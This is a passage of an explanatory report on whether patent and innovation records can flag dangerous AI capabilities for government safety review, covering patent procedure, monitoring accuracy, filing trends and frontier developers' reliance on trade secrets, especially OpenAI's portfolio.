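# Identifying AI inventions for safety review through patent and innovation data

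## What patent and innovation records contain, and what a safety review needs from them

A patent is a temporary right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. Governments grant it on the condition that the inventor describes the invention in enough detail for others in the profession to understand it and develop it further. Patent offices have published millions of these descriptions, each with dates, an owner and references to earlier work, and companies have searched them for decades to see what their rivals are working on.

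The same records might serve AI safety. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that officials need to learn of dangerous capabilities before anyone builds the systems that have them, because otherwise a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without their knowledge. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) uses the term "ecosystem monitoring" for the broader job of collecting information about who is active in AI, what is changing and with what effects, and describes it as an underdeveloped part of AI governance. Patents are an obvious source to try because they are public, dated and already sorted by technology. Some analysts consider patent data a usable monitoring tool, while sceptics say the capabilities that matter most never reach a patent office. Others want patent offices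 to screen applications for danger as they arrive.

### One application, from filing to product

Engineers at Tarn Software, a made-up company, have written a program in which a language model searches for security flaws. The model reads a piece of software, proposes inputs that might crash it, runs them on an isolated copy, and uses the crash report to choose the next inputs. Tarn wants to patent the method.

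Tarn's lawyers start with a provisional application, a quick and cheap filing that sets a filing date. No examiner reads it, it isn't published, and it can never become a patent by itself. Under the procedure in *Step 1*, the guide for applicants from the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), Tarn then has 12 months to file a full application. The provisional date becomes the invention's priority date, the earliest filing date it can claim.

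The full application contains a description, which explains how the flaw-hunting loop works, and claims, the numbered sentences that define what Tarn could stop others from doing. A company may mention a language model in passing in the description but claim something else, so an analyst who searches descriptions will collect a different set of "AI patents" from one who searches claims. American patent law also affects how claims are worded, because it treats algorithms as abstract ideas. Thomas and Murdick (2020) explain in *Patents and Artificial Intelligence* that an applicant must therefore claim more than the algorithm itself, for instance an improvement in how a machine works.

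Besides this text, a patent record contains structured data that makes patents searchable in bulk. Classification codes sort inventions by technology under shared international schemes. The record also names the inventors and usually the owner, and it cites earlier patents and papers. Some citations come from the applicant and some from the examiner, so the list may include work the inventors had not read.

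Tarn cannot add new information to the application after filing it. If the company swaps in a stronger language model a year later and the program starts finding flaws in operating systems, the description in the application stays the same.

The USPTO then publishes the application promptly after 18 months from the earliest filing date, which for Tarn means six months after the full application. Most patent systems have much the same rule. An applicant can ask for earlier publication, though the USPTO needs about 14 weeks to process it. An applicant can also opt out. According to USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication*, it must ask when it files and certify that it has not sought and will not seek protection for the invention anywhere that requires publication at 18 months. If Tarn opted out, the first public record would be the granted patent, and if the application failed there might never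 be one.

Examination usually starts after publication. *More Visibility Into Patent Timing at the USPTO* (2026), by the law firm Miller Johnson, puts the average wait for a first substantive response at 22 months from filing. For Tarn, that is 34 months after its provisional application. The wait may shorten, since the USPTO (2026) reported in April that it was issuing more first responses than it was receiving new applications within a fiscal year, for the first time in nearly a decade. In China, applicants have up to three years to request examination.

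The examiner searches earlier patents and literature and writes to Tarn with objections. Tarn's lawyers argue back or narrow the claims, sometimes over several rounds. The correspondence goes into a file history that outsiders can read once the application is public. If the two sides agree, the office grants the patent. The application and the grant are separate documents, and the claims granted often differ from those the company asked for. According to figures Thomas and Murdick cite, only a little over half of American applications succeeded. A refusal matters less to a safety reviewer than to an investor, because a method works just as well if an examiner rejects it as obvious.

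A granted patent also doesn't authorize its owner to use the invention. It gives the owner a right to exclude others, and *Ownership and Assignment*, a chapter of USPTO's examination manual, states explicitly that this does not include a right to use the invention. Tarn could run its program before filing, during examination and after a rejection.

If Tarn also files in Europe and China, one invention produces several applications and perhaps several grants, which together form a patent family. The European Patent Office (EPO) builds families automatically from the priority claims that link the filings. EPO's *DOCDB simple patent family* defines a simple family as one whose members share exactly the same priorities and cover a single invention. EPO's *Patent families* also describes extended families, whose members cover similar content. *Insight into different types of patent families*,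 an OECD paper, found that the common definitions gave identical results for about 75% of families with priority dates in the 1990s. Counting documents instead of families makes a larger difference. Thomas and Murdick's worldwide AI database held 287,532 documents but only 155,770 families, so counting documents would have overstated the number of inventions by about 85%.

Records continue to accumulate after the patent is granted. Tarn must pay fees 3.5, 7.5 and 11.5 years after the grant to keep the patent for its full term, which ends 20 years after the full application was filed. Continued payment is weak evidence that the owner still values the method. Later patents may cite Tarn's, and each of these forward citations is a dated link between two inventions. If Tarn sells the patent, the transfer is called an assignment. Recording it at the USPTO is optional, but buyers have good reason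 to do so, because a buyer who waits more than three months can lose out to a later buyer who did not know about the first sale. The USPTO does not check whether the document is valid, and the public can generally see it only once the application is public.

The last step, use in a product, leaves the least complete record. Tarn may print the patent number on its security product, or it may use virtual patent marking, which means printing a web address that leads to a list of patents. According to de Rassenfosse and Higham in *Wanted*, companies do this because marking gives the public notice and can increase the damages a court awards for infringement. If Tarn uses the program only internally, it has no product to mark.

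### The records around the patent

Other kinds of innovation data can fill in what the patent leaves out. A licence lets another company use the method while Tarn keeps ownership. The USPTO will record a licence on request, but private parties can choose not to disclose theirs. Federal agencies must submit their own licences and other interests in patents for recording, but an agency can have an entry placed on a Secret Register that is closed to the public.

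Research grants are easier to trace. When a contractor keeps the American patent rights to a federally funded invention, the patent must open with a statement naming the contract and the agency. PatentsView, a research database from the USPTO, extracts these statements and links inventors and organisations across documents. Its data run through December 2025.

Acquisitions can make it hard to tell from patent records who controls a patent. The USPTO accepts merger certificates as links in the chain of ownership, but a buyer can take over a whole company and leave its patents in the old company's name. Holding companies cause a similar problem. Thomas and Murdick note that some of Alibaba's patents are held by an owner in the Cayman Islands. Someone has to match the names of related companies before the records can be used to identify who controls each patent.

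Software now does much of this joining. IPWatchdog's *Every Patent Is a Spy Report* (2026) describes tools that combine patents with scientific papers, government grants, hiring data, investment and corporate filings to work out where a company is heading. Such combinations are not always maintained. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Saying goodbye to ORCA and PARAT* announced that PARAT, a free tool that tracked AI papers, patents and hiring at hundreds of companies, would close in May 2026. Its data remain available for download but stop at October 2025.

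### What a reviewer could do with a flag

A safety review is an official or independent examination of an invention or AI system for serious risks. A flag triggers the review by notifying the reviewer that a particular owner's document is worth examining. The next steps depend on the reviewer's powers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists several that would apply here, including mandatory reports on what a model can do, evaluations by governments or third parties, and inspections of developers.

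In Tarn's case, an official might first ask which language model drives the program, what the program has found, and who has access. Evaluators could then run it on software with known flaws and count how many it catches. A government could also try to keep the method from spreading by requiring a licence to export it or by issuing a secrecy order, which forbids publication of the patent application and withholds the patent.

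To support a safety review, a flag must identify the right inventions, arrive in time, raise few false alarms and cover the developers that matter.

### Inventions and capabilities

Patents are hard to use for identifying what needs a safety review because they concern inventions, while safety reviewers mostly care about capabilities. An invention here is a described method, and a capability is what a trained system can do. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines capabilities as the range of tasks or functions a system can perform, and how competently it can perform them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a more demanding philosophical account, on which a system has a capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Both definitions concern performance, but patent examiners compare an application's text with the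 law and with earlier texts, and do not run the program.

Systems that use the same invention can have very different capabilities. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes several things that shape what a system can do: pre-training on large amounts of data, later training that refines the model, "scaffolding" (extra software around the model), and additional computing power at the moment of use. Tarn's loop is scaffolding, and its patent would read the same whatever model the loop was built around. With a weak model, the loop might find a few trivial crashes, but with a strong one it might find serious flaws that no software vendor knows about.

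Capabilities can also grow without a new invention. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's performance and its size, and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. A developer who trains a larger model by familiar methods may produce a system that finds software flaws without Tarn's loop, and the developer would then have nothing new to patent.

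A patent is therefore better evidence of what a developer is trying to do than of what its systems can do. That evidence can still be useful, because measuring capabilities directly is also difficult. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* warns that test results depend heavily on the examples chosen and on how the tester presents the task, which makes it particularly hard to show that a capability is absent. *The Closing Window* adds that benchmarks often fail to capture important capabilities. Flagging a patent is useful if it leads a tester to the right system, even if the patent proves nothing about that system's performance.

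### Timing, false alarms and coverage

How early an invention must be flagged depends on the intended response. A secrecy order is pointless once the application is public, so only someone who sees applications before publication can prompt one in time. Questions and tests remain useful later, provided the system has not already spread. The 18-month rule also delays evidence of trends across whole fields. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and related rights, found in its *Patent Landscape Report* that papers on generative AI rose steeply in 2023, after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Patent families rose less, and WIPO expected the surge to become more visible in patent data only from 2024 onwards.

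Suppose 10,000 AI patent families appear in a year and 50 of them deserve a safety review. A program flags 200 families, including 40 of those 50. Its precision, the share of flagged families that deserve review, is 40 out of 200, or 20%. Its recall, the share of families deserving review that it flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Reviewers would open 160 files unnecessarily and miss ten inventions that deserved review.

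The program in this example wrongly flags only 1.6% of the 9,950 harmless families. If that rate rose to 5%, there would be about 500 false alarms and precision would drop to roughly 7%, with recall unchanged. When the thing sought is rare, even a small error rate can produce far more false alarms than real finds. Real volumes are also much larger. WIPO counted almost 230,000 AI patent families published in 2023, and even at the 1.6% rate the program would flag around 3,700 harmless ones in a year like that. Whether this is tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. A company can answer a letter with five questions in an afternoon, but a mistaken secrecy order would keep it from getting a patent.

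Recall calculated this way covers only inventions in the patent record. Suppose 100 inventions that year deserved a review, and the owners of half of them filed nothing and kept them as trade secrets. If the program found 40 of the 50 patented inventions, its recall would still be 80%, although it had found only 40 of the 100 that deserved a review. If the missing inventions belong mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, a program could do well on every set of patents used to test it and still miss the systems a reviewer would most want to examine. The number of patents a company owns is a poor guide to whether it is a frontier developer. The three largest owners of generative-AI patent families in WIPO's count for 2014 to 2023 were Tencent, Ping An Insurance and Baidu, and the top 20 included State Grid, China's state-owned electricity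 company.

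## The case for monitoring AI through patent data

People who recommend patent data to governments usually want officials to see where AI development is heading and who is doing it, which is a wider task than picking out one dangerous invention. Thomas and Murdick wrote for policymakers planning for the effects of AI, and offered patent data as a guide to which areas were growing fastest, which countries were most active and which organisations had made the key inventions. Their publisher, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, has since built far larger tools on the same idea.

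### Why use patents at all

Governments often judge a research field by its inputs, such as spending on research and development. Patent applications are an output, filed once the research has produced an invention. Thomas and Murdick point out that a patent must also describe the technology in an invention such as an AI-controlled robot, while other sources on the same robot may focus on its market or ethics. An applicant who leaves out too much risks losing the patent, a penalty that doesn't apply to press releases.

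This incentive has limits. CSET warns that applicants choose their words strategically to keep competitors away from the invention and defend their claims in court, which often makes the text dense and full of legal jargon. Even so, an analyst can usually work out what kind of task the invention performs. Thomas and Murdick labelled each patent family in their database by its technique, function and field of use, so a speech-recognition tool for controlling a self-driving car would count under machine learning, speech processing and transportation. The function label is the most useful to a safety reviewer because it comes closest to describing a capability.

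Patent records are also public. A regulator who wants developers to report what their models can do needs a law and the developers' compliance, but anyone can read published patents, including those of foreign companies that would ignore the regulator's requests. Paul Keller, a patent litigator writing for IPWatchdog, calls patent databases one of the richest open sources of technological intelligence. He notes that governments, intelligence agencies and sovereign investors already analyse them with AI systems that can process millions of documents at once. These readers presumably find useful information, though much of it will concern rivals' plans, and a commercially important method may be harmless.

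### Mapping the field without a list of topics

An official who searches only for known dangers will miss unfamiliar ones. CSET addresses this by deriving groups of related inventions from the data. Its researchers merged 130 million patent documents into 70 million families. A multilingual text model then turned each family's title, abstract and the wording of its classification codes into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. The researchers linked families that had similar texts or cited one another, and an algorithm divided the resulting network into 116,370 clusters.

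CSET found at least one AI patent in 30,841 of its patent clusters, or 26.5%, which gives some idea of how widely AI has spread. AI patents made up between 10% and 25% of a cluster on detecting when people fall, and 50% to 75% of one on finding nodules in lung scans. CSET interprets a low share as a sign that a technology has only begun to adopt AI, but it also suggests that AI may be just one of several ways to do the job. An analyst can't determine which explanation is right from the share alone.

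Suppose an official is worried about automated hacking. The Map of Patents, a public tool that the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) built from these clusters, covers 107 patent authorities and lets the official select only clusters that contain both AI and cybersecurity patents. ETO's *Chart the innovation landscape* presents the Map as a way to find trends without defining topics in advance. The official could sort the remaining clusters by growth and see who owns the most patent families in each. If one cluster concerned flaw-hunting programs like Tarn's, the official would learn the names of several companies working on such programs.

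Tarn's own application would be harder to find. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the Map isn't built for finding individual patents, and it lists only selected ones from each cluster. Its growth rating also counts families by the date of their first grant, so a rush of applications wouldn't change a cluster's rating until examiners started granting them.

### What the counts have tracked

The best way to test patent counts is to check them against a well-known technological change, such as the one in generative AI. For much of the past decade, the field's leading method was the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones, so that both improve. Large language models have since become the central technology, and diffusion models now underlie many image and video generators.

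WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) picks up all of this. Generative AI families doubled in a single year, from 18,862 published in 2024 to 37,808 in 2025. The growth was very uneven, as WIPO's counts for some of the categories show:

| Patent families published | 2023 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | about 14,000 | 37,808 | 2.7 times |
| Large language models | 881 | over 14,100 | 16 times |
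| Diffusion models | 441 | nearly 4,000 | 9 times |
| GANs | 2,370 | 5,245 | 2.2 times |
| Software and code | 339 | 1,616 | 4.8 times |

(The last row sorts families by what the system handles, so it overlaps with the others.)

Other sources had already shown that language models had overtaken GANs, so this result is useful as a check on the method. The patent counts moved in the right direction, but late. In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's launch, GAN patent families still outnumbered language-model families by almost three to one.

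The rise of AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human oversight, is a more recent trend and more obviously relevant to a safety reviewer. *IFI Insights* (2026), published by IFI CLAIMS, a company that sells patent data, counted 209,518 AI patent applications worldwide in 2025 and classed 9% of them as agentic, up from 5% in its previous study. In the United States the share was 15%, up from 7%. The company's press release, *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026), adds that worldwide applications for agents rose 59% in one year and 137% in two. The release did not label the 15% as a US figure, and Axios's *Patents for AI agents accelerate* reported it as a global one.

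Applications on agents make up nine percent of IFI's total, or nearly 19,000. The three biggest filers, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, made 664 of them, or about 3.5%. Work on agents is therefore spread across very many owners, and a regulator who spoke only to the famous companies would hear about little of it. Bulk data is good at revealing this kind of spread.

The totals differ widely between sources. WIPO found more than 435,000 AI patent families published in 2025, over twice the number of applications IFI counted, even though one family can include several applications. Part of the gap may come from dates, since WIPO counts by year of publication and IFI describes its applications as filed in 2025. Most of it probably comes from different definitions of AI, because WIPO's figures are partly based on IFI's own data. The counts for generative AI are much closer, at 37,808 families for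 WIPO and about 48,000 applications for IFI. As a result, generative AI makes up 8.7% of AI patenting in WIPO's figures but 23% in IFI's. Changes within one series are safer to rely on than the level of any series.

Even the changes can mislead when vocabulary shifts. WIPO assigns families to model types from their titles, abstracts and claims. Language models are by definition autoregressive, meaning they produce text piece by piece, each piece depending on those before it. Yet WIPO's "autoregressive" category reached only 557 families in 2025, probably because applicants now write "large language model" instead. The opposite effect may inflate IFI's figures for agents, since IFI finds them partly by keyword and "agent" has become fashionable.

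The speech category poses a worse problem for safety review. WIPO reports that the number of patent families on speech, voice and music fell in 2024, while companies were developing voice cloning and real-time speech models. It suspects that newer audio systems run on general-purpose models, so their patents are counted in other categories. An official using this series to track the risk of voice-cloning fraud would have concluded that the risk was falling.

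### Does volume reflect invention or filing strategy?

Mondaq's *Global AI Patent Surge*, a commentary for patent attorneys, accepts that many AI patent applications will face problems before they are granted, but argues that their volume "reflects genuine trends in inventiveness". But companies decide how many applications to file, and can increase that number without inventing more.

SoftBank, the Japanese telecommunications and investment group, was not listed among the leading owners of generative AI patents in WIPO's 2024 report. In the 2026 update it is the largest owner in the world, with 2,985 patent families, nearly all of them filed in 2023 and published in 2025. Japan's yearly total rose from 398 families in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, and the country overtook South Korea.

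WIPO connects the burst with SoftBank's broad turn towards AI, which includes computing platforms in Japan, a large stake in OpenAI and a Japanese language model called Sarashina. That describes the company's strategy fairly, but a steady research programme would also have produced applications in the first half of 2024. Those should have been published by the end of 2025, and SoftBank had hardly any. The filings look more like a campaign. SoftBank says that a staff competition in May and June 2023 drew about 52,000 suggestions for using generative AI in ten days. TelecomTV's *In the quest for AI immortality, Son also rises* describes its founder, Masayoshi Son, telling investors that he had come up with 630 inventions in eight months, and setting up five offices to file the patents. Neither account links these ideas to the families in WIPO's count, but a company that gathers ideas on this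 scale could plausibly file 3,000 applications in a year.

China raises the same problem on a larger scale. Inventors there account for roughly three-quarters of the generative AI families published in 2024 and 2025. Thomas and Murdick say subsidies and tax breaks for filing may have encouraged Chinese companies to favor quantity over quality. In 2017 only 26% of applications from domestic applicants in China succeeded, compared with 68% of those from foreigners. They also give reasons not to dismiss the Chinese record. By 2019 the Chinese office was granting 45% of the applications it examined, not far below the American rate, and Chinese applicants were filing abroad much more often.

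### Cleaning the counts

Defenders of patent monitoring reply that analysts can correct for these problems, and to a large extent they can. The simplest correction is to exclude SoftBank, whose filing campaign distorted the ranking of countries but had little effect on the global trend. Without SoftBank, Japan would have had about 850 patent families in 2025, still more than double its 2023 total, and worldwide growth between 2024 and 2025 would have been about 85% instead of 100%.

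Another option is to count only patent families published in two or more jurisdictions. Filing abroad costs money, so applicants tend to reserve it for patents they expect to use. Only 3,297 of the generative AI families published in 2025, about 9%, met this test, up from 1,931 in 2023. By this stricter measure, generative AI patenting grew by about 70% in two years, compared with 170% by the raw count. The true figure may lie in between, because many applicants file at home first and abroad later, and the newest families have had less time to be published elsewhere.

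ETO uses a similar measure in its Map, which ranks clusters by the share of patent families filed in several jurisdictions. It chose this measure partly because the data arrive quickly. Grants are a stronger sign of quality, but they take so long that the Map's ranking by grants leaves out the latest three years. Analysts can also weight patents by later citations, but these also take time to accumulate.

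Some researchers trace technologies through the text of patents instead of counting documents. Market Business News' *US patent study traces foreign inputs in 54% of technologies* describes an October 2026 working paper by Tarek Alexander Hassan, Aakash Kalyani and Juan Cruz Lopez Del Valle, who searched 13 million American patents for the names of 20,786 technologies. They treated an older technology as a "parent" of a newer one if it appeared in at least 10% of the newer one's patents filed within five years of its emergence. This method shows which technologies a new one grew out of, which a count cannot. It would be slow as a warning system, because a new technique needs a name and several years of patents before its parents can be identified.

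These corrections can hide dangerous inventions, because they are designed to separate valuable patents from worthless ones, and a patent's value doesn't show whether the invention is dangerous. If Tarn filed only in the United States, its flaw-hunting program would work just as well as if it had filed in five countries, but an analyst who counted only international families would miss it. That analyst would have discarded about 91% of the generative AI families published in 2025. A sensible monitor would use the cleaned figures to judge trends and keep the full set for searching.

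### What a safety reviewer can take from the trends

After these corrections, patent data is still good evidence of commercial effort. The cleaned counts still rise, they followed the move to language models, and they show companies putting more work into agents and code. Individual portfolios can also show where a company is putting its effort. PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), a vendor's analysis, found that many of OpenAI's published filings closely match its product launches. A government testing body with a limited budget could reasonably treat the growth in agents and code as a reason to build tests for systems that write and run software unsupervised, and could use the lists of patent owners to help decide whom to approach.

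Patent data is not enough to determine how good AI systems are. The number of patent families grows when models improve, but also when ordinary companies find uses for existing models. State Grid, the Chinese electricity company, published 853 generative AI families in 2024 and 2025, a rise that WIPO associates with running power grids, predicting maintenance and planning infrastructure. This is important information about how AI is spreading through the economy, but it has little bearing on what the most capable models can do.

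The trends also don't show whether any particular invention is dangerous. A cluster of patents on automated flaw-hunting would grow at the same rate, and have the same share of families filed abroad, whether or not one of its programs could break into operating systems. For some developers, there would be no patent to examine. DeepSeek had no patents on its technology in IFI's data, though WIPO credits it with showing in early 2025 that competitive reasoning models could cost far less than people had assumed.

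## The case that the most important capabilities stay out of patents

Sceptics of patent monitoring think DeepSeek's absence from IFI's data is closer to the rule, though it might be a quirk of one company. They believe the developers with the most capable models have little reason to patent the methods that make those models capable, and good reasons not to.

### Why a developer might keep a method secret

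Suppose Tarn's engineers discover that training their language model on a certain mix of old crash reports and repaired code doubles the number of flaws it finds. Tarn could apply for a patent on this training method or keep it as a trade secret, which is commercially valuable information that its owner protects by not disclosing it.

Once the patent office published Tarn's application, competitors in countries where Tarn had no patent could read how the method worked and copy it legally. People disagree about how much an AI company has to reveal. *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024), a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, notes that applicants needn't include a model's code and that OpenAI describes its architectures and training methods only broadly. A reader replied that applicants must also disclose the training data, and doubted that many would be willing to.

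Even with a patent, Tarn would struggle to catch anyone copying the method. A competitor infringes a patent claim only if its product or method has every feature in the claim, and these features are steps in a training run on the competitor's own computers. Tarn would see only that a rival product had become better at finding flaws.

Infringement of one of OpenAI's own patents, on editing text, could be hard to prove from a product alone. Most steps in the claim that IPKat reproduces are visible to a user, such as giving an instruction and getting back edited text. But the claim also requires repeated rounds of training based on the model's output. If a competitor sold an editor that looked identical, OpenAI would still need evidence of how the competitor had trained the model behind it.

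According to PatentVest, OpenAI patents what competitors can observe and keeps the rest secret. A trade secret lasts only until someone else works out the method, but for a training recipe that may be long enough to make secrecy worthwhile.

A company in a hurry can get a patent while the method still matters, so slow patent offices are a weaker reason to avoid patenting than they first appear. Getting a patent can take three to five years, according to IPKat, and a training trick may be obsolete by then. But OpenAI got some of its American patents within nine or ten months of filing by asking for accelerated handling and, in some cases, by skipping the provisional application. A company that skips the provisional application gives up part of its protection.

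IPKat takes this haste as a sign that OpenAI wants to be able to enforce its patents, but in *Our approach to patents* (2025) the company pledges to use them only defensively, unless another party threatens a claim against it or harms it or its users. Dennis Crouch (2024), who writes about patent law, thought the pledge too ambiguous to be a meaningful commitment. Who is right hardly matters for a safety reviewer, because both purposes favour patents on visible product features. A patent is useful for attack or defence only if its owner can show that a rival is infringing.

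Earlier publication can also keep a method out of patents. OpenAI published its work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and on how models improve with scale. Inventors in the United States have a year after their own publication to file, so PatentVest slightly overstates the effect when it says this permanently bars anyone from patenting those ideas. OpenAI released its speech-recognition model in September 2022 (*Introducing Whisper*, 2022), applied for an American patent seven months later and got it. European law has no general grace period, so the release would have ruled out a European patent on whatever it made public.

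The sceptics' point about published methods should worry a reviewer least, because anyone can read those methods in the papers. Secret methods are a bigger concern, and they may be more common than they used to be. ETO's *OpenAI*, the company's profile in the now-closed PARAT tracker, lists 166 AI research articles between 2015 and 2025 and only 28 AI-related patents. But OpenAI's public AI research shrank by 11% between 2020 and 2023, as its models were becoming commercially valuable.

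### What patent law excludes

Some AI methods would have trouble getting a patent even if the developer wanted one. The American rule against patenting abstract ideas covers mathematical formulas and mental processes as well as algorithms. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law* (2024) explains how courts apply this, using a two-step test named Alice/Mayo after two Supreme Court cases:

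1. The court asks whether the claim is directed to an abstract idea, a law of nature or a natural phenomenon. If it isn't, the claim passes.
2. If it is, the claim survives only if its other elements add an "inventive concept". Running the idea on an ordinary computer isn't enough.

In the first step, USPTO examiners check whether a claim recites an abstract idea and, if it does, whether it builds that idea into a practical application, for instance by improving how a computer works. In the office's examples, a claim to a chip with artificial neurons arranged in a particular way is eligible, but a claim to a general method of finding anomalies in data with a trained neural network is not.

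If Tarn claimed "using a language model to find flaws in software", the claim would be at risk because it resembles the anomaly detector. A claim that spelled out each step of the flaw-hunting loop would have a better chance, since it describes a specific improvement in computer security.

European patent law has a similar effect. The European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such", but an applicant can get past this by including a computer in the claim. The harder test is whether the invention is inventive, because examiners count only features that help solve a technical problem. The European Patent Office's guidelines treat using a neural network to detect irregular heartbeats as technical, but not sorting documents purely by what their text is about, however clever the mathematics. A training method that makes a model better at conversation in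 general could therefore be harder to patent in Europe than one that makes it better at controlling a machine.

These rules push applicants towards concrete products and uses and away from general methods, but they don't rule out patents on training. *Tracking the evolution of AI with patents*, a 2025 report by IFI CLAIMS, includes among its examples a Google patent for training neural networks to perform machine learning tasks. Google faces the same law as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the law can't explain why those two companies file so many fewer patents.

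### How little some frontier developers file

IFI CLAIMS's *Inventing AI* (2026) lists 671 US AI patent applications from Google for 2025, 585 from Microsoft and 401 from Nvidia, but only 27 from OpenAI and seven from Anthropic. IFI found none from DeepSeek or xAI.

OpenAI's total rises only to 35 worldwide, and Anthropic's to eight. In IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time*, IFI's Lily Iacurci attributes part of the disparity to companies that prefer trade secrets. Musk told the television host Jay Leno that "patents are for the weak".

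Factors other than secrecy could also explain the gap. Google is far larger, sells many more products and has had patent lawyers for decades, while OpenAI filed nothing of its own before mid-2022. The figures are also older than they look. IFI describes the applications as filed in 2025, but most applications filed that year were still confidential when it published the report in mid-2026. It probably counted applications published in 2025, which would mostly reflect work from 2023 and the first half of 2024.

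The zero and near-zero counts are especially doubtful. IPWatchdog gives Alibaba only four applications, although its affiliate Ant Group alone has 353 generative AI families in WIPO's count, probably because the search didn't link all of Alibaba's holding companies. IFI's count of eight applications for Anthropic is also hard to interpret. PatentVest says Anthropic originally filed only about one of its roughly 17 patent families, on an agent that operates software, and bought nearly all the others. The eight applications may include several from that one family, or some from families Anthropic bought.

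### How many patents OpenAI has

OpenAI is the best-documented of the companies that file few patents, but published totals for it range from 28 to 140. The two hardest to reconcile are WIPO's 35 filings and PatentVest's 69 families. Lumenci's *OpenAI Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2025) and GreyB's *OpenAI Patents* (2026), both from other patent-data vendors, help explain the gap.

| Source | Date | What it counted | Total |
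|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 2015 to 2025 | AI-related patents filed | 28 |
| WIPO | Late 2025 | Filings | 35 |
| Lumenci | September 2025 | Simple families | 38 |
| Lumenci | September 2025 | Documents | 58 |
| PatentVest | July 2026 | Families, including 20 bought | 69 |
| GreyB | 2026 | Families | 75 |
| GreyB | 2026 | Documents | 140 |

Purchases account for the largest part of the difference. Of PatentVest's 69 families, 16 came with the chip company Rain and four with the database company Rockset, which leaves 49 that OpenAI filed itself. Lumenci reports just one acquired patent, but its list of OpenAI's most-cited patents includes two that PatentVest traces to Rockset. An analyst relying on Lumenci's ownership data would have mistaken pre-2022 database work for OpenAI's.

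The dates also matter because PatentVest looked at OpenAI's portfolio more than half a year after WIPO did, and more of the company's applications had been published by then.

PatentVest also uses the word "family" loosely. It lists an American and an international application on ChatGPT's memory separately, though they have the same title and the EPO would normally put such a pair in one family. PatentVest estimates that the 69 families describe only 34 to 36 distinct inventions, but that estimate must apply only to the 49 families OpenAI filed itself. The 20 purchased families cover about 20 inventions, so including them would leave only about 15 for OpenAI's own filings, and PatentVest describes more than twice that many.

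GreyB's total is the least reliable, because the same page lists 140 patents in 75 families and later 110 in 58. Still, once purchased patents and duplicates are removed, the sources are compatible with OpenAI having filed a few dozen inventions of its own. In generative AI alone, WIPO counts 1,083 patent families for Google and 865 for Microsoft.

### What OpenAI's patents cover

PatentVest sorts the 49 families into 11 groups. The largest, with seven, is about serving a model to developers and includes a method of reusing earlier work when prompts repeat. Image and video generation and the chat interface have six each, and writing and running code has five. Memory, agents that operate a computer, and coordinating agents have four each. Most of this is close to products OpenAI sells, though one application covers assistants negotiating with other people's assistants, which PatentVest couldn't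 match to any product.

PatentVest concludes from this that OpenAI has no patent on a model's architecture, a pre-training recipe or an alignment method (a way of making a model behave as its developer intends). If true, this would be the strongest evidence for the sceptics. But PatentVest's own table lists six patents under "training/scaling/safety", and several of them fit the conclusion badly.

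The clearest case is the Whisper patent, *Multi-task automatic speech recognition system* (2024, US12079587B1). It claims a way of using a trained model. The user's system obtains a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) that someone has trained on labelled audio in several languages. It then produces a transcript by giving the model one marker for the language and another for the task, such as transcribing or translating. The model also predicts timestamps unless a further marker switches them off. Training appears in the claim only as a property of the model, so a competitor could train on the same data, control the model in some other way, and not infringe.

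The description contains much more than the claims. OpenAI explains how to filter the training data, for example by discarding transcripts in all capitals or without commas, which a machine probably wrote, and transcripts in a different language from the audio, except translations into English. The description also gives the amount of data, 680,000 hours, and includes charts of how performance changes with model size. Someone who searched only the claims would miss this detailed training recipe. But the recipe wasn't news by the time the patent became public, when the USPTO granted it in September 2024, because OpenAI had released the model and code almost two years earlier, in 2022.

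Another patent in the group, US12387007B2, is about removing personal information from text. Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents 2025* dates the grant to August 12, 2025. According to PatentVest, whose summaries rest mainly on patents' descriptions rather than their claims, a large "teacher" model learns to tell a public name in a news story from a private one in a medical record. A smaller "student" model learns from the teacher and removes the personal information.

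This closely resembles a tool that masks personal details in training data, described in OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025). If the patent covers that tool, it protects a small part of how OpenAI prepares its training data, the sort of hidden step that a company would keep secret under PatentVest's rule.

Patent application US2024362421A1 covers detecting sexual, hateful or violent content and content about self-harm. PatentVest describes a training loop that repeatedly cleans its data and adjusts the model until the results settle, along with a check for models that react to a single loaded word. OpenAI has published similar work in *A holistic approach to undesired content detection in the real world* (2024), which covers labelling instructions, data quality control and a search for rare examples. This is safety technology, but it filters text without changing what the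 model being filtered is able or inclined to do.

Other patents fit PatentVest's conclusion even less well. US12073299B2 has "contrastive pre-training" in its title and covers a way of training models to represent text and code as numbers for search. PatentVest calls the engine in one of the Sora video applications a "diffusion-transformer", which is an architecture. The text-editing claim that IPKat reproduces ends with steps that include "aligning the language model". Several applications on code describe a method in which a model writes programs, the system runs them against tests, and the results become new training data. A safety reviewer would want to know about this method because it could steadily improve a model's programming without human labels.

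PatentVest's statement is wrong if taken literally, but a narrower version is true. Nothing in these patents explains how OpenAI trains its flagship language models from start to finish, or how it makes them follow instructions safely. WIPO similarly finds product-level innovations in the portfolio rather than foundational model architectures, and infers that OpenAI still relies on trade secrets and speed.

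Even the narrower claim is a problem for a safety review, because large-scale training strongly affects what a model can do. The claim also covers only the patents that were public by July 2026, when most of the applications OpenAI had filed since early 2025 were still confidential.

### The developers that do file

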